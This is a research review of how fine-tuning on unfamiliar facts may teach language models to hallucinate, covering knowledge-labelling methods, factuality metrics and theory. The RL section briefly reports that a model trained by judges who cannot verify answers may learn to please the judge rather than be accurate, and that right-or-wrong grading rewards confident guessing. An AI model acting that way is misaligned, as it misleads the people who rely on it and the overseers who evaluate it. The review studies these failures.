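# Fine-Tuning on Unfamiliar Knowledge as a Cause of Hallucination in Language Models

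## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and the errors it can cause

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, a failure that most researchers call hallucination. One suspected cause is the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model had not already learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, the middle size of a family of Google models, "Where is Benedict located?" 170 times under varied prompts. The model never gave the correct answer, "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota. It produced Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, among others. Fine-tuning on this question and answer trains the model to write "Hubbard County" anyway. The model may learn where Benedict is,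 but it may also learn the broader and more harmful habit of naming a plausible place whenever someone asks for one, and the change to its weights may disturb facts it already had.

### How the training works

Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of raw text, adjusting its weights so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The weights store facts that recur in the text, and the model can later produce these facts, called its parametric knowledge, without documents or a search engine. A base model does little besides continue text, so Gekhman and colleagues had to show PaLM 2-S four questions with answers, all of the same type as the new question, to get short answers from it.

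Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on demonstrations, each a prompt paired with the response the model should reproduce. Human annotators or other models write the responses, usually without knowing what the base model knows. The sets can be small. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations. They point out that a factual demonstration teaches both how to answer and which facts to state, and that ordinary SFT does not separate the two. SFT is a form of behavior cloning, which means learning to act by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions. The suspicion that copying a better-informed demonstrator teaches guessing first arose from work on behavior cloning.

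The quantity that SFT minimises is the next-token cross-entropy loss. For a prompt *x* and a demonstrated response with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it is

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the demonstrated token. Treat each answer as a single token, and suppose some probabilities for the sake of illustration:

- "Where is Paris located?", target "France", probability 0.9: loss = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11
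- "Where is Benedict located?", target "Hubbard County", probability 0.001: loss = −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.91

Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the target. Once "Hubbard County" also reaches 0.9, its loss is 0.11, the same as for "France". The loss depends only on the probability, whether that probability rests on thousands of sentences about Paris or on a single pair that the model has seen a few dozen times. Expressing uncertainty does not lower the loss either. If a model put 95% of its probability on "I don't know", it would have at most 5% left for the county, so its loss on the Benedict example would be at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

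The formula describes only how training changes the answer in the demonstration. Experiments are needed to determine how the same change to the shared weights affects every other answer.

### Three kinds of error

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. Following an earlier survey, they use the word for a statement that a model presents as true but that contradicts facts about the world. They exclude cases where a model contradicts a text it was given, such as a document it has to summarise. Becker and colleagues use the word in the same way. This is the sense that matters for fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, though the errors it covers differ a good deal.

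A lost answer is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S who founded Science of Mind, its most probable answer was "Ernest Holmes" under every prompt. If a fine-tuned version names somebody else, that answer is lost. The fact may be gone from the model's weights, or the model may still store it but output a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases together.

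"Louisiana" is an unfounded answer to the Benedict question. The model never knew the answer, so this is not a case of forgetting. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", would be better. A guess like this is occasionally right, but it is still unfounded.

The remaining kind of error is a false claim inside a long response. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, on ordinary demonstrations and asked it about the Brandenburg Gate. The model correctly described the gate as a neoclassical monument in Berlin and an emblem of German unity, but wrongly added that it commemorates the Peace of Westphalia and is made of white marble. An automatic checker found seven true claims and six false ones in the response, and could not settle two others. The subject was plainly familiar to the model, and the errors were in details that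 nobody had asked for.

Gekhman and colleagues mainly measure accuracy on test questions, and they made sure that no person, place or thing in the test set also appears in the training set. Fine-tuning therefore gives a model no chance to learn the answers that the base model lacked, so a fall in accuracy must come almost entirely from lost answers. The design works well for measuring that loss, but about a third of the test questions (3,462 of 10,481) were unknown to the base model. In the models whose results are broken down by type of question, accuracy on that third never passed 3.2%, so the score on those questions barely changes whatever the model does. A wrong answer such as "Louisiana" gets zero, and so does "I don't know".

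A test made up only of questions about invented people would also be incomplete. It would catch unfounded answers but would not show whether the model can still name the founder of Science of Mind.

Short questions also cannot stand in for long text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported statements. Accuracy also fell towards the end of a biography in every model they tested. They suggest that early facts, such as nationality and profession, appear most often in pretraining text, and that an early error leads to later ones. A one-line answer is too short to show this decline. Gekhman and colleagues say that their practical advice still needs validation on long text. Even when a checker finds a false claim in a long response, the error doesn't show whether the model lost the right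 answer or never knew it, as in the Peace of Westphalia example.

### Measuring short answers

The standard method for short answers is closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a question without any documents and a program compares its reply with the reference answer. Under exact match, the reply counts as correct only if the two strings match, so "Minnesota" would be marked wrong for Benedict. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 replies rejected by exact match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were broader or narrower than the reference. Exact match therefore understates what a model knows, though not by much on questions this simple.

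Their questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built to test search systems in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and turned them into questions using fixed templates, such as "Where was [E] born?", for 24 relations. TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has more varied wording and contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts. It began as a reading test with supporting documents, which closed-book studies leave out. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and the usual form has no option to abstain.

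When a model can abstain, accuracy on the questions it answers is misleading on its own. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the base model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, down from all of them. The share of all test questions answered correctly therefore fell from 43.0% to about 36.3% (61.8% of 58.7%). This is a loss of coverage, which is how many correct answers or claims a model gives, as opposed to the share of its answers that are correct. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the person asking.

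### Measuring long responses

A biography has no reference string to match, so Min and colleagues cut the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a trusted source. Each such statement is a claim. The score of a response is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, and FActScore is the average of that fraction over the responses. Formally, with *A* for the list of claims in response *y*:

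$$f(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } A \text{ that the source supports}}{|A|}, \qquad \text{FActScore} = \text{mean of } f(y) \text{ over prompts that the model answers}$$

In the first version, people checked claims in biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at about $4 a biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Wikipedia supported about 80% of its claims about the most frequently mentioned people and 16% of those about the rarest, so the score directly reflects gaps in parametric knowledge. Min and colleagues then automated the checking with a search step and a second language model, and applied it to biographies of 500 more people. The best automatic versions gave overall scores within two percentage points of the human ones, but they are less reliable on individual claims.

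The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the same assumptions. The last is the most artificial, since "she was an actress" counts as much as the name of the film that made her famous. The label "supported" describes only whether the source backs a claim, so a supported claim can still be unknown to the model, as "Benedict is in Hubbard County" is to PaLM 2-S.

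People with Wikipedia pages are a narrow sample of what users ask about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real chatbot conversations, and checked the models' descriptions against web pages. Just over half of the names have no Wikipedia page. Becker and colleagues use 500 entries from this set, which later papers call WildHalu, alongside 500 biographies, and report two figures for each set. The first is the share of supported claims pooled over all responses, which gives longer responses more weight. The second is a modified FActScore that counts each refusal as a fully supported response instead of leaving refusals out, as the original does.

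That change can account for most of a gain in score. One of their methods removes facts the base model cannot reliably recall from the demonstrations, and it raises FActScore on biographies from 34.1 to 76.4. The model trained on the filtered demonstrations refused 252 of the 500 requests, while the ordinary model refused four. If refusals are excluded, as in the original definition, the averages are roughly 34 for the ordinary model and 52 for the other. These averages are still not directly comparable, because the people that model declined to describe were mostly ones the ordinary model got wrong. On the 248 people both models described, the share of true claims rises from about 49% to 56%, while the number of true claims per biography falls from 14.7 to 10.3.

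The model became somewhat more accurate when it answered, but most of the 42-point gain came from refusals. These were largely justified. For example, the model refused to write about Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The ordinary model had described her as a Swedish singer who appeared at Eurovision, with 21 false claims for every true one. Becker and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher score as better writing at equal coverage.

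Zhao and colleagues also use a stricter score, which gives a response one point if every claim in it has support and zero if any claim lacks support or the model refuses. On their ordinary score, which ignores refusals, Claude 3 Haiku led with 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but Haiku answered only 73% of the prompts. On the strict score, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 led all other models by six points. Refusals explain part of the reversal. The rest may come from the strict score giving zero to a long answer with a single mistake.

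Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside any FActScore. Their 2023 comparison shows why both are needed, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4 refused less often and gave 61 facts per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT.

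## Why copying a better-informed demonstrator could teach guessing

Researchers suspected that SFT teaches guessing before experiments tested the idea. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) advise developers to avoid introducing new knowledge during fine-tuning, because doing so may train a model to guess. They credit the warning to Leo Gao, who wrote about behavior cloning in 2021, and to John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, who applied the idea to chatbots in 2023.

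### From behavior cloning to chatbots

In its 2021 form, the argument covers any agent that learns by imitation. Someone who knows a building well rarely stops to ask for directions. An agent that copies recordings of her will ask just as rarely, although it does not know the building, and will turn left or right with the same assurance. The recordings contain her choices but not the knowledge behind them. If *h* stands for the fact that the demonstrator knows and the agent doesn't, the agent's best imitation of her answer *a* to a question *q* is

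$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_h P(a \mid q, h)\, P(h)$$

This amounts to drawing a value of *h* at random, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each value is, and then acting as if the agent had observed it. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to Benedict being in Louisiana. An informed demonstrator always names the place without hedging, so the model's best imitation is to write "Louisiana" 30% of the time, also without hedging. A reader who sees "Louisiana" cannot tell that the model gave it only a 30% chance.

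A gap in skill has the same effect as a gap in information. An agent that copies a demonstrator who is better at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. Developers could try to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but they would get no warning if they left something out, because the agent would guess the missing piece.

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to language models in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he described a base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, a demonstration with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to answer from the graph. But a demonstration that gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches the model to answer without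 the information if that title isn't in the graph. Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes the demonstrations, and predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) limited the claim to questions that a model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. He thought an unfamiliar example could have two effects. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which he considered harmless but of little use, since developers want it to handle questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up.

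### The argument in four premises

1. Some demonstrations contain facts that the base model does not know, because the demonstrator knows more than the model.
2. The loss falls when the model gives the demonstrated answer, whether or not the model has any basis for it.
3. The model learns "answer questions like this with a specific name or date" more easily than it learns each new fact.
4. The habit carries over to questions outside the training set, including those whose answers the model doesn't know.

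If all four hold, SFT on correct answers produces unfounded ones. The demonstrator's honesty is no protection, since everything she wrote was true.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when the demonstrator knows less than the model. An annotator who honestly writes "I don't know" trains the model to withhold an answer it could have given. Schulman, as reported by The Decoder, describes this reverse case as training on "incorrect answers", but answering "I don't know" is enough to cause the problem.

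Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it copies a demonstrator who knows everything and so never abstains, it will answer all 100, and 40 of its answers will be guesses. Now suppose the demonstrator knows 40% of the answers, and that which ones she knows has nothing to do with which ones the model knows. She abstains 60% of the time. If her abstention rate is *a* and the model's is *r*, the part of the loss that depends on *r* is

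$$-a \ln r - (1-a)\ln(1-r)$$

which is smallest when *r* = *a*. The model therefore learns to abstain on 60% of questions. Nothing it knows helps to predict which questions she would skip, so it applies that rate everywhere. It withholds 36 of the 60 answers it knew and still guesses on 16 of the 40 it didn't.

| What the demonstrator knows | Known answers given | Known answers withheld | Guesses | Justified abstentions |
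|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 40%, unrelated to what the model knows | 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 |
| 40, all of them among the model's 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| The same 60 as the model | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last two rows assume that the model can tell which answers it knows. All the rows assume that it samples its replies in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always gave its most probable reply would abstain on all 100 questions in the second row, because "I don't know" would have a probability of 60% and no answer could exceed 40%.

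Real cases probably lie between the second row and the third. People and models both tend to get famous facts right, so a model is less likely than average to be able to answer a question that a person skips. The second row assumes no such correlation, which simplifies the arithmetic but is pessimistic.

### Where the argument could fail

The second premise follows directly from the formula for the loss. The others depend on facts about particular models and data.

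The demonstrator may be better informed than the model on some subjects but not others. A large base model may know more chemistry than the annotator but less about her home town, so the same demonstrations could teach it to withhold answers about chemistry and to guess about towns. The gap is clearer when a weak model copies a strong one. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of open models, on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and replies from the web, then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Meanwhile, the share of outputs that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

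This looks like the failure Schulman predicted, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Gudibande and colleagues did not sort the demonstrations by what LLaMA already knew, and they suspect accuracy fell because the conversational training data didn't match the tests. When they used about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%, against 31% for ChatGPT itself. So copying a better-informed model doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. The rise doesn't rule out more guessing, though, because the accuracy score doesn't penalize wrong answers.

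Several readers of Goldberg's note asked why the model should not just learn the facts. One argued that Schulman's reasoning works only if fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge alone. If training updates every weight, it resembles further pretraining, and the model can learn that the film is called "Solo". Models can learn such facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 8,000 unfamiliar facts until it could answer about 95% of the questions about them. But the model learned the question-and-answer format within the first one or two passes through the data, before it learned the new facts. The third premise requires this order, which makes sense because thousands of demonstrations share the format while each fact appears in only one. Learning the film's name later does not train the model out of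 the habit of answering.

The same experiment undermines Goldberg's view that memorising an unfamiliar pair is harmless. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had already known fell by about 15 percentage points. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to interference between similar facts rather than to a habit of answering learned by imitation. They tested only questions that the model had once answered correctly, so their result does not show whether imitation causes unfounded answers.

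A model with a usable sense of what it knows might learn a better rule, such as "answer when the fact is familiar". Schulman thought models have this sense, at least for simple questions. But if the demonstrator always answers, training doesn't teach the model to use it, because abstaining only raises the loss. The sense becomes useful only if the demonstrations include abstentions that match the gaps in the model's knowledge. The fourth premise therefore depends on the training data as much as on the model.

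The harder objection is that base models already guess. Before any fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S guessed where Benedict is when given only a few examples in its prompt, so SFT can't be the origin of guessing. But SFT can make guessing reliable, since a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, as Goldberg points out. SFT can also add the authoritative tone that Gudibande and colleagues measured.

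Another reader of Goldberg's note cited a chart in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored. In the chart, models hallucinated less after SFT than base models did, and less than models trained further on human feedback. Someone else replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT models did better than the further-trained ones only at the largest size. Goldberg never claimed that SFT teaches models to fabricate in summaries, so the chart counts against the argument only if it covers questions that a model must answer from memory. But a comparison with the base model is still a fair request, since a fine-tuned model that guesses often may guess less than the model it came from.

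### Guessing that begins in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why base models guess even if they were trained only on true sentences. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Use the language model as the judge: if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count the statement as valid, and otherwise as an error. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

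$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err_judge is the share of test items that the model misjudges and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, concerns the statements above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the total that the training distribution gives them.

A birthday missing from the model's training data has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as wrong. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and err_judge is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

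A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows for this because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives here, so its δ is 1. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution because it tends to make δ small. If a model's total probability for the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated.

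A model can be calibrated in this sense and still show the overconfidence that worried the critics of behavior cloning. If it has no information about a date, it can correctly give 15 June a probability of 1/365 but write "15 June" without expressing doubt, so the reader sees the date and not its low probability.

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. If *s* is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*, then with at least 99% probability

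$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min |E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Roughly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which covered only text produced without a prompt. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, that older framework also had no notion of truth beyond the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version includes questions and the reply "I don't know", and lets the set of errors be the set of falsehoods.

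These bounds describe base models, and the second one does not constrain the error rate when the fine-tuning set is small. For the 3,468 demonstrations that Becker and colleagues used, its square-root term is about 1.4, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The other half of the account is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Suppose the model that knows 60 of 100 answers gets a tenth of its guesses right. It scores 64 if it guesses on the other 40 and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer were penalized one point, guessing would lower its score to 28. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't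 know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

This account supplies what the imitation argument lacks. Pretraining explains why a base model can produce a plausible wrong date. Demonstrations that always contain an answer teach the model to give that date when asked, and right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to train the habit away afterwards. The mathematics also overlaps, because in this account's model of arbitrary facts, the training data contains an answer to a question at some fixed rate and an abstention otherwise, and the rate does not depend on what the learner knows. This is the under-informed demonstrator in the second row of the table.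 Becker and colleagues also make this link, describing SFT on unknown facts as rewarding valid-looking answers under uncertainty.

The accounts differ more on remedies. Better demonstrations should reduce guessing if imitation is the main cause, even when the benchmarks stay the same. But if grading is the main cause, developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to discard the more cautious ones, however good the demonstrations were. Both effects can operate at once, and a theorem about base models cannot show which is larger.

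### Reinforcement learning as a cure

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that imitation needs to be combined with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Goldberg reasoned that demonstrations show only right answers, while scoring can also penalize wrong ones. A model that makes things up will sometimes be right, but most of its inventions will score badly, so over time it should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. In Schulman's account, demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit an error, and RL can teach it when to do so.

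Whether this works depends on the scores. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so RL would strengthen guessing. Goldberg suggested high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that the balance is hard to get right. A model that never writes "I don't know" also can't be rewarded for abstaining, so it first needs some supervised training on abstentions, which may teach it to abstain too often.

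Schulman described further problems with OpenAI's 2023 methods. The reward model, a network that stands in for human judges, predicted which of two answers people would prefer but not how much better it was, which is a weak signal for teaching a model exactly where to stop answering. Long answers made this worse because they usually mix true and false statements. The people comparing answers often lacked the information to check them, so the method rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a model trained this way may learn to please the judge rather than to be accurate.

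Later evidence offers loose support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that instruction tuning with human feedback improved truthfulness on several evaluations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala says that training after the base-model stage reduces both hallucination and calibration, and that nothing in principle prevents it from eliminating hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the simple example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it can answer only a very small range of questions.

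Goldberg also claimed that RL is necessary, because developers do not know what a model knows and so cannot keep unfamiliar facts out of the demonstrations. This is the weakest part of his argument, because if developers can test a base model's knowledge well enough, they can choose or rewrite demonstrations to fit it, and supervised training does not have to teach guessing.

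## How to test whether a model knows a fact

A developer who wants to keep unfamiliar facts out of the demonstrations must first decide which facts are unfamiliar. This is hard to judge from the model's answers alone, because they vary. PaLM 2-S sometimes correctly names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, and sometimes names Belmopan, the national capital. Its reply depends on the examples in the prompt and, when the program picks words at random, on chance. Because the model can name the capital but often fails to, whether it knows this fact depends on how reliably it must answer to count as knowing.

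Researchers avoid this dispute by using an operational definition. They choose a test procedure and a cut-off, and count a fact as known if the model's result meets the cut-off. The same fact can count as known under one procedure and unknown under another, so a claim about "unknown facts" means little unless it specifies the test.

### SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues call their procedure SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. It treats a fact as known if the model can produce the answer when prompted with the question. For each question they did the following:

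1. They drew four solved examples at random from questions about the same relation. A question about someone's occupation, for instance, came after the occupations of four other people.
2. They took one answer by greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token.
3. They took 16 more answers by sampling, in which the program picks each token at random but favours the likelier ones. The temperature, which controls how random the choice is, was 0.5. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0.
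4. They repeated all this with 10 different sets of four examples, which gave 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones, and compared each answer with the reference by exact match.

Two fractions summarise the result:

$$P_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad P_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{160}$$

They determine which of four categories the question belongs to.

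| Category | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Share of EntityQuestions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

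Gekhman and colleagues state these shares, but their counts for the 81,700 training questions give slightly different figures of 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%.

Two invented questions illustrate the categories. For "Who designed the Corvale Bridge?", the model's greedy answer is right under 1 of the 10 prompts, and 12 of its 160 sampled answers are right. The fractions are 0.1 and 0.075, so the question is MaybeKnown. For "Where was Ilse Tarn educated?", its greedy answer is wrong under every prompt, but 40 of the sampled answers are right. The fractions are 0 and 0.25, so the question is WeaklyKnown, a lower category, even though the model gave the right answer about three times as often. Gekhman and colleagues give greedy answers precedence because they hold that a model should consistently give an answer it knows.

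If all 40 of those sampled answers had been wrong, the question would be Unknown. One correct reply in 170 is enough for a fact to count as known, so a lucky guess can satisfy the rule. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing on each draw has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 draws. This matters most when a question has few plausible answers. Only 5% of the questions "Which country is [E] located in?" are Unknown, compared with 54% of the questions "Where was [E] educated?". The model surely knows more about countries, since it got more than half of those questions right under every prompt, but a guess at a country is also more likely to be correct than a guess at a school.

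The procedure requires 170 model calls per example, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset, which is one reason Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model. When they used fewer than 10 sets of examples, fine-tuned models correctly answered more of the test questions labeled Unknown, so using fewer sets mislabels more known facts as Unknown.

### Checking the labels

No independent record exists of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues could only check whether their labels predicted later behaviour. If a model really doesn't know a fact, it should still fail to state it after fine-tuning on other facts. As mentioned earlier, the fine-tuned model answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly. Accuracy also fell in the expected order across the categories. After fine-tuning on a natural mixture of facts, the model at its best stopping point correctly answered 98.0%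 of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown.

The labels therefore predict well what the model can say later, but they are weaker evidence of what its weights contain, because a fact the model stores but cannot retrieve would fail the same check.

Invented facts would remove most of the doubt about what a model already knows, since no model can have learned them. Gekhman and colleagues considered using them but decided against it. If both the subject and the answer are invented, the experiment leaves out the most common case, in which the model has learned about the subject but not the fact in question. If the subject is real and only the answer is invented, the new fact may contradict something the model already stores. For example, training on "Barack Obama was born in London" would overwrite a stored fact instead of adding a new one.

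### Cheaper tests

A single call is enough to show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) describes experiments in which models proposed answers to questions and then judged them. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the probability that the model gives to "True" is called P(True). The paper reports that larger models were well calibrated on true/false questions in a suitable format, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right. It also describes models trained to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they could answer a question. This predicted probability is called P(IK), for "I know". The predictions carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were poorly calibrated.

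Gekhman and colleagues adapted P(True) to test knowledge by proposing the reference answer instead of the model's own. They labelled a fact unknown if its P(True) fell below a threshold, and they tried every threshold. When SliCK and P(True) labelled the same share of test questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of P(True)'s unknowns than of SliCK's. SliCK therefore did better, although the researchers describe the comparison as preliminary. The criterion was whether a model could produce an answer, which also favoured SliCK, because P(True) measures whether a model recognises an answer, and that is often easier.

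A compromise is to sample fewer answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 7B with a few examples and sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question. They used the number of wrong answers as the question's unfamiliarity score and classed a training example as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. For MMLU, where each answer is a letter, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter. They classed a question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which corresponds to a probability below about 70%.

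This is a much stricter standard than SliCK's. SliCK counts the question about Ilse Tarn as known, with a quarter of its sampled answers right, but here it would get about nine wrong answers out of 12 and count as unfamiliar. "Unfamiliar" in Kang and colleagues' experiments therefore covers many facts that Gekhman and colleagues would call WeaklyKnown or MaybeKnown, and a result about one group need not hold for the other. Scores based on 12 samples are also noisy near the cut-off. A question that a model answers correctly exactly half of the time has a 39% chance of counting as unfamiliar.

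The choice between a lenient and a strict test depends on which mistake does more harm. A lenient test counts some guesses as knowledge, so the developer keeps some demonstrations of facts the model doesn't know. A strict test discards facts the model only partly knows, including MaybeKnown examples, which turned out to be valuable for training.

The method that takes the least compute is to count how often a person or place appears in text, or how many people view its Wikipedia page, and treat rare subjects as unknown. This requires no model calls. Models do make more errors about rare subjects, as Min and colleagues found in biographies written by ChatGPT. But the count is the same for every model, and it measures how well known the subject is, not the fact, so it misses obscure facts about well-known subjects, such as a famous actor's shoe size.

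### Stored facts that a model does not recall

All the tests that sample answers have the same blind spot. A model that never gives the right answer may never have learned it, or it may store the answer and fail to retrieve it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge of this second kind by changing the definition. In their account, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For one question,

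$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

*K* depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or P(True). Internal scores can use the model's activations. If an internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external one, the model has what some researchers call hidden knowledge.

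The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model marked them. If the reference answer had not come up, the researchers added it. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's activations for a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

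The Volvo B58, a bus, shows how the scores differ. Its maker is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2's answers and the reference answer together made a list of two correct names and four wrong ones. Pairing each correct name with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| Score | "Volvo Buses" (correct) | "Volvo" (correct) | "BMW" (wrong) | "BMW Group" (wrong) | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
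| Probability of writing the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3/8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8/8 |

The other two wrong answers, "Stellantis" and "BMW engines", scored low on every measure. The P(True) row also shows that testing only the reference answer can overstate what the model knows, since "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" both scored 0.980.

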